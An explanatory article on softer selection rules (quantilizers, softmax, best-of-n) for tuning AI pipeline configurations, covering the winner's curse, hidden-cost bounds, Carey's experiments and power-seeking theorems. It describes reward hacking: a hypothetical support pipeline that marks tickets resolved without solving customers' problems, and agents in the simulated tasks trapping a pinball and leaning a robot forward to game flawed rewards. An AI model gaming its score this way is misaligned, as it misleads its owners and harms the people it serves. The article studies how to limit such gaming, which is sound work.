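# Quantilized, softmax and best-of-n selection among candidate AI pipeline configurations

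## What is being selected when an AI pipeline is tuned, and why not take the top scorer?

An AI pipeline is a program that does a job by calling a language model one or more times, usually with tools such as a search engine or a database. Somebody has to decide which model to call at each step, how to word its instructions (the prompt), how much randomness to allow in its output, which tools to connect and what order the steps run in. One complete set of these decisions is a *configuration*. Even a small pipeline has more possible configurations than anyone could try, because a prompt can be any text.

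Developers can make these choices by hand, or a program can generate many candidate configurations, score each one on test cases, and keep the top scorer. Keeping the top scorer optimizes strongly for an imperfect measure, so the winner may rank first because of the measure's errors. Quantilization, softmax selection and best-of-n sampling with a small n optimize less strongly. This lowers the expected score but keeps the selection closer to what the generating process would have produced on its own.

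### One round of outer search

*Outer search* is the process that generates, scores and selects configurations, as distinct from the work a configuration does once deployed. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a pipeline as a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node is one call to a language model, with four settings: the model, the prompt, the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) and the output format. The edges fix the order of the calls, and AFlow writes them as ordinary code, so a pipeline can contain loops and conditions. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds memory, tool use and planning to the same scheme.

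One round of AFlow's search runs as follows.

1. The search picks an earlier configuration to build on, by a partly random rule that favours high scores.
2. A *proposer* writes a modified version. A proposer is whatever generates candidates: a person, a random sampler or, in AFlow's experiments, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It receives the earlier configuration, a record of which past changes helped or hurt, and logs of the answers.
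3. AFlow runs the new configuration five times on a validation set, the test cases reserved for this purpose, and averages the scores.
4. If the average beats the best so far, the new configuration becomes the best so far.

The search returns the best configuration it has found after at most 20 rounds. Its goal is W* = arg max G(W, T), meaning the configuration W, out of all possible ones, that gives the evaluation function G its largest value on task T. *AdaptFlow* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) states nearly the same goal, but averages over a distribution of tasks instead of using a single task.

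A configuration's *score* is the number that the search can compute. Its *true value* is how good it is by the standard its owners care about. These should be kept separate, but neither formula does so. If score and true value always agreed, arg max would be the right rule.

### Lucky winners

Scores contain noise. For pass/fail scoring, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of cases. If a pipeline solves 70% of cases in general, its score on a 200-case test set has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points.

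Suppose the proposer writes 100 candidates, each with a true accuracy of exactly 70%. Their measured scores scatter around 70%, and the search keeps the highest. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score roughly 78%, 8 points above its true accuracy. Picking the maximum introduces this bias, even though each score is unbiased on its own.

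*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, and statisticians also call it the *winner's curse*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that comparing a few prompts on the same labelled texts is enough to produce it, even without training the model. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases. With 200 cases, it is about 5 points for 10 candidates and 10.5 for 1,000. With 800 cases and 100 candidates, it is about 4.

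The 8-point figure is based on independent errors, but candidates tested on the same cases have correlated errors. A test set that happens to be easy raises every score, which does not help one candidate overtake another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many evaluations, the variance of the difference between two models' results is about equal to the variance of one model's results. For two models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.5. The part of the error specific to each candidate then falls from 3.2 to about 2.3 points, and the winner's excess falls from 8 to about 5.7. Rewrites of a single prompt may be more alike than two different models are. If any two candidates differ in outcome on only a tenth of the cases, the same calculation gives an excess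 of about 4 points.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner usually has some merit as well as luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, where 173 systems had entries. It estimated that the top score, 79.2%, was inflated by 0.9 points. The inflation would have been nearly 5 points if all 173 systems had been equally good and their errors independent. Still, 0.9 points is more than the median gain per new record in 2025, which was 0.8 points.

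Prompt tuning often relies on far fewer cases, which makes the winner's curse much larger. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions over many generations. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. They then tested the results on 600 held-out items that were not used for selection. When each selection used only 16 items, the last winner's score was between 13 and 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. They also tested GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer that rewrites instructions after reviewing failures, on sorting bank customers' questions. With 16 validation items, the measured improvement was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2.

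These numbers are a good reason to distrust a winner's score, but a weaker reason to choose a different candidate. If every candidate's error has the same bell-shaped spread and there is no prior reason to favour any of them, the top scorer is still the best choice, though its expected performance is lower than its score. In the statistical model that Hu and Tang use, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain rises linearly with its measured gain, so correcting for error doesn't change the ranking within a generation. It can change whether the top scorer is judged good enough to replace the current configuration.

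Even there, stricter rules did not help over whole runs. A gate calibrated on pilot data ended 2.1 points below the plain keep-if-better rule, with a standard error of 1.1. Enlarging the selection set from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-sorting task, but produced no detectable rise on grade-school mathematics.

The natural remedies for noise are to use more test cases and to compute the reported score on a separate set. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, add that it is worth estimating how well the whole procedure (tuning with a given budget, then deploying the result) performs on fresh data, rather than the score of the candidate that happened to win. This approach also suits softer selection, because a rule that involves chance has to be judged on all the candidates it might pick.

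### Exploits

An *exploit* is a configuration that scores high because of an error in the score, not because it does the task well. Its advantage is the same on every test set, so averaging over more cases does not reduce it.

As an example, a company tunes a pipeline for customer-support tickets. A configuration consists of a model, its instructions, its access to the order database and the conditions under which it may close a ticket. The score is the share of test tickets closed, and the true value is the share of customers whose problem gets solved. The two usually go together, which is why the company chose this score. But 1% of the time the proposer generates an exploit, a configuration that closes tickets without solving the customers' problems. Its instructions might tell the model to send a courteous reply and mark the matter as resolved. Exploits close almost every ticket, so we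 assume that they all score above every other candidate. The unhappy customers are a *hidden cost*, a harm that the configuration causes and the score does not record.

The highest-scoring configuration the proposer could produce is always an exploit, even though only 1% of configurations drawn at random from it are exploits.

Testing on more tickets makes this slightly worse. With 200 test tickets, a configuration without an exploit might occasionally outscore one with an exploit by luck, but with 20,000 it will not. Held-out tickets don't prevent the problem either if the company scores them the same way, because an exploit closes new tickets as readily as old ones.

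If the company has noticed the problem, it should fix the score, for instance by counting reopened tickets as failures. Softer selection is meant for errors that nobody has noticed yet. The 1% rate and the clean split in scores are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. In a real search, nobody knows the rate beforehand, and some exploits would land in the middle of the ranking.

### One answer, or one configuration for every query

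Most of the theory of softer selection is about choosing a single answer or action. For example, a chatbot drafts 16 replies to a question, a scoring model ranks them, and the user sees the top one. The process then repeats for the next question. Outer search chooses a pipeline once, and that pipeline handles every query until someone replaces it. Zhu and colleagues note that AFlow and ADAS, an earlier system that also searches over pipelines written as code, typically produce one static pipeline for an entire set of tasks. Some systems fall in between. AdaptFlow adjusts its pipeline to each cluster of similar tasks, and Li and colleagues mention MaAS, which chooses an architecture for each query.

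The same probability theory applies whether the candidates are answers or configurations, but a given probability can have different consequences for the people affected. Suppose 10,000 tickets arrive in a month, and each draw has a 1% chance of picking an exploit. If the company draws separately for each ticket, about 100 customers get a brush-off, and the number stays close to that every month. If it draws a configuration once and uses it for every ticket, there is a 99% chance that no customer gets a brush-off and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 either way, so any guarantee about *expected* harm is the same in both cases, although a company might reasonably feel very differently about them.

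Selecting a configuration is easier to check than selecting chatbot answers, because a person can read the one winning configuration before deploying it but can't read every answer before it is sent. However, scoring configurations takes a lot of computation. Each candidate needs a full pass over the test cases (five passes in AFlow), which keeps the number of candidates small.

### Softer rules, and how to measure what they change

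The *base distribution* gives the probability that the proposer generates each configuration before any selection by score. In the ticket example, exploits together have a probability of 1%. This definition fits a proposer that never receives scores. It fits AFlow less well, because AFlow's proposer receives the results of earlier rounds, so its proposals already reflect some selection. In practice, a search draws a finite *pool* of candidates from the base distribution and scores only those.

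Three rules choose less sharply than arg max over the whole distribution.

- A *q-quantilizer* draws at random, in proportion to the base distribution, from the top fraction q ranked by score, and so makes no configuration more than 1/q times as likely as it was before.
- *Softmax selection* picks a candidate with probability proportional to its base probability times exp(λ × score), where λ sets the sharpness: at λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and at a very large λ the top scorer nearly always wins.
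- *Best-of-n* draws n candidates independently from the base distribution and keeps the top scorer, so that n = 1 is a plain random draw and a larger n means stronger selection.

We can compare such rules by how far each moves the choice from the base distribution. The *density ratio* of a configuration is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over what the rule selects. It is measured in nats and is zero when selection leaves the base distribution unchanged.

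In a small example, the ticket configurations fall into three kinds, and a rule shifts probability between the kinds without changing the proportions within each kind.

| Kind of configuration | Base probability | Probability after selection | Density ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Careful | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 1.61 |

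The KL divergence is the sum of the logarithms, each weighted by its probability after selection: 0.30 × (−0.69) + 0.65 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 1.61, or about 0.20 nats. The rule does some good by raising the share of careful configurations to nearly two in three, but it also makes exploits five times as likely. Exploits add only 0.08 nats to the total because the rule still picks them rarely.

Taking the top scorer of the whole distribution is the extreme case, in which all the probability goes to the exploits. If the exploits tie for first place and the rule draws among them in proportion to the base distribution, each has a density ratio of 100, and the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

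## How does a quantilizer choose, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer caps the density ratio at a number its user sets beforehand. Under the top-scorer rule, that ratio reached 100 for exploits. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in 2015 with an AI agent choosing its own actions in mind, and presented it in 2016 at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that causes a stock market crash while trying to win money, because its goal doesn't account for crashes. Her theorems also apply to configurations, since they require only a set of options, a base distribution over them and a number to rank them by.

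### Drawing from the top fraction

Each configuration x has a base probability p(x) and a score s(x). Given a fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1, the rule works as follows.

1. Rank all configurations by score, highest first, with ties in any order.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. If the last configuration would push the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
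4. Draw one of the counted configurations at random. Each one's chance is its counted probability divided by q.

The "top tenth" is therefore a tenth of the base probability, not a tenth of the number of configurations. If the proposer generates one plain prompt 8% of the time and that prompt ranks first, it takes up 80% of the top tenth. At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches choosing the highest-scoring configuration the proposer can produce.

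In the ticket example, suppose an ordinary configuration closes 60 of every 100 tickets, a careful one closes 80 and an exploit closes all 100. Ordinary and careful configurations solve the problem in every ticket they close, while exploits solve none of the problems.

| q | Ordinary | Careful | Exploit | Expected score (tickets closed) | Expected true value (problems solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
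| 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 68.2 | 67.2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The expected score rises all the way down the table, while the number of problems solved rises and then falls sharply. The peak is at 0.4 because the example treats all careful configurations as equally good. In a real search, a smaller q would also select the better careful configurations, so these figures are not a general guide to choosing q.

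*Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems right for an agent acting in the open world, because its designers would need a distribution over everything a person might do. Outer search already has a proposer to draw from. It can't rank every possible configuration, but it can draw a pool of N, score them, and pick one at random from the top m.

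This version also caps the density ratio, and the cap is exact. Whatever the scores, each of the N draws has at most a 1/m chance of being the pick. Each draw is configuration x with probability p(x), so summing over the N draws gives a probability of at most N × p(x)/m that the rule picks x. The density ratio is therefore at most N/m. With a pool of 50 and a pick from the top 5, the ratio is at most 10, the same as for q = 0.1. About 60% of such pools contain no exploit. Another 31% contain exactly one, which the rule then picks one time in five, and the remaining 9% contain more. Before anyone draws the pool, the overall chance of deploying an exploit is about 10%, but if a particular pool turns out to contain three exploits, the chance is 60%.

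### Why hidden cost grows by at most 1/q

In step 4, the quantilizer picks each configuration x with probability Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be the hidden cost of x, in any units, as long as it is never negative. The expected hidden cost under the quantilizer is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/q) c(x) = E_p[c]/q,

where E_p means the average under the base distribution. That is the whole proof. As MIRI puts the result in numbers, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much in expectation as a draw from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

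The proof makes no assumptions about the score or about which configurations carry the cost. The bound therefore holds even if the score is wrong in ways nobody has imagined, and it covers every kind of hidden cost. Setting c(x) = 1 for configurations with any given unwanted property and 0 for all others shows that selection makes that property at most 1/q times as likely.

In a month with 10,000 tickets, a configuration drawn from the base distribution brushes off 100 customers on average, one chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer brushes off 1,000, and one chosen by a 0.01-quantilizer brushes off all 10,000. Both quantilizers reach their worst-case bounds exactly because the exploits fill the top of the ranking, which can happen even with quite an ordinary exploit.

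The bound is also only a multiple of the expected harm from sampling the proposer directly. If the proposer wrote exploits 10% of the time instead of 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer could pick an exploit every time without exceeding the bound.

The condition that c is never negative matters because it stops hidden benefits from cancelling out hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of the base distribution has a hidden benefit worth 50 tickets and the other half a hidden harm worth 50. If the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer always picks from that half and loses 50 tickets, even though the average hidden effect is zero. The theorem still holds because c counts only the harm, which averages 25 under the base distribution, and 25/0.5 is 50. Taylor recognized this limitation, and MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary options tend to have very high or very low value.

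MIRI identifies repeated games as another weakness, because the cap applies to a single draw. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions by replacing the unknown cost with an unknown penalty term in the reward. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the resulting policy, so quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

### No other rule gets a higher score at the same worst-case cost

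Drawing from the base distribution keeps hidden cost down, but it ignores the score. Taylor also proved that among all rules that guarantee the same limit on hidden cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected score.

Suppose the owners know only that the hidden cost c averages k under the base distribution p. For any selection rule R, let x* be the configuration with the largest density ratio R(x)/p(x). The hidden cost could be k/p(x*) at x* and zero everywhere else. This cost function averages k under p, and its expected value under R is k × R(x*)/p(x*). No other cost function with the same average has a higher expected value under R, so the worst-case expected cost of R is k times its largest density ratio. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, a rule must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q.

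What remains is to get the highest expected score under that cap. Each configuration can hold at most p(x)/q, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. If a rule leaves room in a high scorer while giving probability to a lower one, moving probability upward raises the expected score. Once no such move remains, every configuration from the top down is full until the probability runs out, and this is the q-quantilizer. In symbols, for any rule R,

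if E_R[c] ≤ k/q for every c ≥ 0 with E_p[c] = k, then E_R[s] ≤ E_Q[s].

When true value equals score minus hidden cost, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least E_Q[s] − k/q. Lowering q raises both the first term and the amount subtracted. In the ticket example, k is 1 ticket per 100, so the guarantee is 78 at q = 0.4 and 72 at q = 0.1. If a company's present pipeline solves 75 problems per 100 tickets, then on the worst-case assumption it is worth replacing with a draw at q = 0.4 but not with one at q = 0.1.

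The weak point is k, which is hard to estimate reliably. Owners can estimate it by closely inspecting a random sample of unselected configurations, but the sample may miss a cost that is very rare yet large enough to add a lot to the average.

### Why a fixed choice has no such bound

A rule that always picks the same configuration x* gives it a density ratio of 1/p(x*). If the proposer generates x* once in a million draws, the expected hidden cost can be a million times the base average. With free-text prompts, the probability of any exact wording may be far smaller than one in a million. In the continuous limit, no single option has positive probability, so no bound exists.

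Penalizing unusual configurations and then taking the maximum does not provide a quantilizer's protection, which comes from spreading probability over many configurations. If a search maximizes s(x) + λ ln p(x), where λ sets the weight on being typical, the penalty may change which configuration wins, but the same one still wins every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes this point about algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of a reward and a measure of similarity to human behaviour. They can all settle on one option, so none of them has a guaranteed minimum performance in the continuous case.

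All this assumes that the hidden cost could sit on one exact wording, which is pessimistic. A prompt that tells the model to send a courteous brush-off has about the same hidden cost however it is worded. If all its rewordings together make up 1% of the base distribution, the relevant ratio for this cost is 100, far below the astronomical ratio for a single wording. So a fixed choice may be less dangerous than the theorem allows, but relying on that requires knowing how the costs cluster, while the quantilizer's bound holds without that knowledge.

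Taking the top scorer from a small random pool is different again, because the winner depends on what the proposer happened to write.

### When the score also misses benefits

So far, the score has left out only harms. Carey considers the case where it can leave out benefits too. Carey's *robust reward problem* has four parts: a set of options, an explicit reward (here, the score), a set of possible implicit rewards (whatever the score leaves out, good or bad), and a distribution over options taken from human demonstrations (the base distribution). True value is the sum of the explicit and implicit rewards. Apart from possible upper or lower limits, we know only that the implicit reward averages at least −k under the base distribution. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention something, but must then get it right in the demonstrations.

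The best rule depends on the limits.

| Limits on the hidden effect | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer | E_Q[s] − k/q |
| Never above c | Quantilizer | E_Q[s] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Top scorer or base distribution | The larger of max s − c and E_p[s] − k |
| No limit either way | Base distribution | E_p[s] − k |

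Where the hidden effect can never be positive, this is Taylor's result. Allowing benefits of up to c makes the guarantee much worse, because benefits in some configurations can hide harm in others when the owners look at the average. At q = 0.1, each unit of possible benefit adds nine units to the possible loss. Suppose some replies in the ticket example could win goodwill worth up to 5 tickets per 100, with k still at 1. The guaranteed value is then the expected score minus 10 at q = 0.4, or minus 55 at q = 0.1.

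If harm has a limit and benefits have none, the top scorer loses at most c. A quantilizer risks the same c and starts from a lower expected score. It also drops the low scorers entirely, and all the hidden benefits might lie there. A plain draw from the base distribution keeps its share of them, which is why it can have the better guarantee. (The theorem claims that no rule can beat either of the two guarantees. The proof supports a weaker and more sensible claim, that no rule can beat the larger one.)

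If harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, even a slight tilt away from the base distribution is unsafe in the worst case. The tilt makes at least one option more likely and another less likely. If the first is hugely harmful and the second hugely beneficial, they can cancel exactly under the base distribution but produce a large expected harm under the tilted one.

For AI pipelines, the rows with an upper limit usually look most realistic, because a pipeline that leaks customer records can do far more damage than any good the score might overlook. But a pipeline's owners can sometimes change which row applies. If they cap refunds, withhold write access and keep a person involved in expensive decisions, the worst hidden loss may be small enough that max s − c is the best guarantee available, in which case they may as well keep the top scorer.

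### Carey's three experiments

Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated control tasks, each with a flawed reward. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward. Video Pinball is an Atari game. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the top fraction q of human plays, ranked by the flawed reward, with q from 0.5 down to 0.01. For comparison, Carey trained one network to imitate all the plays and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the flawed reward.

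| Task | Human plays | Flawed reward | True objective | Quantilizers against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

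(The two contributors' shares of the Hopper plays add up to 3,735, so one of the figures contains a slip.)

The optimizers exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Every quantilizer did better than the optimizers. Compared with plain imitation, quantilization did better on one task and slightly worse on two, so the abstract's claim that it "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong.

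The results also don't match the theory. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, but the guarantee for quantilizers applied only to Video Pinball, because it was the only task in which the hidden effect had an upper limit. Carey points out that, unlike in the theorem, the networks saw only a sample of human play and reproduced the chosen plays imperfectly. The sample size may explain much of the mismatch. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about 4 games, which is very little to train a network on, while the top 1% of the Hopper plays is 38.

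These experiments date from 2019 and used small networks. Outer search also deploys the selected configuration itself, not a learned imitation of it, so it avoids one of the two gaps. The losses in Mountain Car and Video Pinball and the win in Hopper are therefore weak evidence about how well quantilizing configurations would work.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with fewer bits?

Suppose we draw a long list of configurations from the base distribution. On average, one in every 1/q entries is in the top fraction q, so the first such entry will usually appear within a few multiples of 1/q places. Writing down its position takes roughly log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 6.6 for q = 0.01 and 20 for q = 10⁻⁶. A perfect optimizer that can send only that many bits, plus some constant, could therefore name a configuration that scores about as well as the quantilizer's pick.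 Quantilization may thus seem to restrain an optimizer only by shortening its messages.

The converse also holds if short descriptions have a high base probability. The best configuration with an n-bit description then has a base probability of at least 2^−(n+b), for some constant b, and a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+b) will do at least as well as that configuration. On this view, a quantilizer is a perfect optimizer with a narrow output channel, and a narrow channel alone does not make a powerful optimizer safe.

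The equivalence holds for scores but not for hidden cost. An optimizer with a 4-bit message still makes a fixed choice from its list, and if the list is fixed too, the 1/q bound does not apply. The constant also matters. Ten extra bits are negligible when n is in the thousands, but they multiply 1/q by 1,024, which would turn a bound of 10 into one of about 10,000. The second half of the argument also requires a proposer that favours short computer programs in general, and a proposer that writes customer-support prompts does not.

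The warning about the base distribution still holds, because a few bits of selection are enough to pick something dangerous if the proposer writes it often. For example, a configuration might include a step that runs its own unrestricted search for whatever wording closes the most tickets. Choosing that configuration even once hands the job to a maximizer. MIRI discusses the same worry for agents that aim only to pass a threshold, since building a maximizer is an effective way to pass it. A quantilizer avoids this to the extent that such steps are rare in the base distribution. If one proposal in 10,000 contains such a step, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one on each draw.

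### Can quantilizers still seek power?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that seems to undercut softer selection altogether. They use "seeking power" to mean moving to positions from which many outcomes remain possible. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

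The same counting argument applies to a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution over outcomes. With q = 1/2, it picks the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3. Death is more likely than survival only when death has the highest value, which happens in two of the six assignments. In general, if a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set, at least n times as many rearrangements of the values make the larger set more likely to be chosen than the smaller one as do the reverse. The proposition also covers softmax and best-of-n selection from a uniform starting distribution.

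This result does not conflict with Taylor's bound. Under a uniform distribution over the three outcomes, survival already has a probability of 2/3, so a cap of twice the base probability does not limit it. The result depends mostly on that uniform starting distribution, which a proposer's distribution need not resemble. It also counts across all rearrangements of a goal, so it may not hold for the particular score a company uses.

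*Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a forum post presenting the paper, calls the usual worries about utility maximization "subtly misguided" but still endorses the theorems. A comment on the post shows that the paper's "most rearrangements favour" relation can be cyclic, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so it cannot serve as a general ranking of outcomes.

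In a pipeline, permissions are the closest equivalent to power, because a configuration that can write to the order database can bring about more outcomes than one that can only read it. If the proposer grants write access in half of its configurations, quantilizing at q = 0.1 provides no protection against write access, since the cap on its probability is ten times one half, which is more than 1. To limit write access, the owners would have to change the proposer or forbid such access.

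### When the top fraction is mostly bad

Taylor's quantilizer theorem limits how much selection can raise the expected hidden cost, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Whether a quantilizer chooses well depends on how score and hidden cost are related among the top-ranked configurations, and the choice can go wrong in several ways.

If q is too large, the rule admits many mediocre configurations, as at q = 0.5 in the ticket example, and if q is too small, only exploits are left, as at q = 0.01. There may or may not be a range in between where most of the top fraction scores well and does little hidden harm. If every configuration that closes more than 60 tickets does so by brushing customers off, the problem is the score, and no value of q will give high scores without the harm.

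Drawing from all configurations that score within, say, 10% of the best one keeps out mediocre candidates, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with drawing from the top 10%. The cut-off depends on the distance between scores, not on how often the proposer writes such configurations, so the density ratio can exceed 10. In the ticket example, the best score is 100 and careful configurations score 80, so this rule would draw an exploit every time. The density ratio would be 100, the same as for taking the top scorer.

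## How far does best-of-n move the choice from the base distribution?

Best-of-n is the pool version of quantilization, except that it always picks the single top scorer, so it caps the density ratio at n. Best-of-10 so limits the expected hidden cost to ten times the base average, just as a 0.1-quantilizer does. Only configurations at the very top of the ranking come near the cap, and simple calculus gives the ratio for the others.

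### The winner's percentile

Replace each configuration's score with its percentile u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower, written as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose for now that scores are continuous, so that no two draws tie. A single draw is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

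f(u) = n·u^(n−1).

A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so f(u) is also the ratio of the best-of-n density to the base density. For n = 10, this ratio is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. Configurations below about the 77th percentile are less likely to be chosen than under a single draw.

The winner's mean percentile is the integral of u·f(u), which is n/(n+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive reason. If we draw one more configuration after the first n, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the winner of the first n beats the new one with probability n/(n+1).

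The KL divergence is the average of ln f(u) over the winner's distribution:

KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u].

Integration by parts gives E[ln u] = −1/n under this density, and so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Winner's mean percentile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 94.1 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 5.91 |

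Going from 10 draws to 1,000 requires a hundred times as much scoring but only about quadruples the divergence from the base distribution. For large n, each doubling of n adds a little under 0.7 nats.

### Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer

The quantilizer and best-of-10 both cap the density ratio at 10. The quantilizer raises the probability of everything in the top tenth by the full factor of 10 and drops the rest, which gives a mean percentile of 95 and a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-10 picks something outside the top tenth 35% of the time, when none of the ten draws lands in it, so its mean percentile and KL divergence are both lower.

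Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a rule they call rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until a score reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is set to accept the top fraction q, this rule is a q-quantilizer. They find that best-of-n gets the better mean percentile for a given KL divergence. At 1.40 nats, for instance, q is about 0.25 and the quantilizer's mean percentile is 87.7, compared with 90.9 for best-of-10. But that quantilizer raises no configuration's probability by more than a factor of about 4, while best-of-10 allows a factor of 10. The largest ratio limits the worst-case hidden cost, so an owner worried about unknown harms has reason to prefer the quantilizer here, and one who cares about average drift has reason to prefer best-of-n.

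Measured by KL divergence, best-of-n is close to optimal. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest mean percentile that any rule can reach at each level of KL divergence. Best-of-n falls short of this maximum by less than one percentage point, and the shortfall is largest at n = 2. The rule that reaches the maximum is softmax selection applied to percentiles instead of raw scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that best-of-n and softmax selection on raw scores are identical for one family of score distributions.

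Gui and colleagues also point out that best-of-n doesn't require an estimate of KL divergence, because the choice of n limits the divergence in advance. A method that penalizes KL divergence has to estimate it from samples, and an optimizer can exploit errors in the estimate. Avoiding the estimate matters for outer search, where it is hard to calculate how likely a proposer was to write a given pipeline.

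### An upper bound, not an equality

Beirami and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of options, ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution. Much of the research on language model training used it as the exact value. One example they name is OpenAI's 2022 article *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization a rule has done.

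Sort the configurations from lowest to highest score and lay them along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its base probability. A draw is a random point on this line. Best-of-n picks configuration x if the highest of n points falls in its stretch, so

P(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ,

where F(x) is the total probability of x and everything below it, and F⁻(x) is the total for everything below it only. In the continuous formula, the ratio n·u^(n−1) climbs steadily along each stretch. A real configuration has just one ratio r, the average over its stretch. The KL divergence is the average of r ln r under the base distribution, and r ln r is a convex function, so replacing a varying ratio with its average can only lower the result (this is Jensen's inequality).

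The difference can be enormous. In Beirami and colleagues' example there are two outcomes, each with probability 1/2, and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence is

KL = ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ),

where h(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities t and 1 − t. Since h is never negative, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 10 it has nearly arrived there, while the formula gives 1.40. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 and the truth is still 0.69. A rule that always picks the better outcome has only doubled its probability, and there is nowhere further to go.

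The formula is nearly exact when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that if no option has a base probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is close whenever n²δ is much smaller than 1. They say that the earlier OpenAI derivation relied on this condition without stating it. A slightly sharper bound replaces δ with the sum of the squared base probabilities, which limits the overshoot to four times the average number of matching pairs among the n draws. Matching pairs can be counted during a search.

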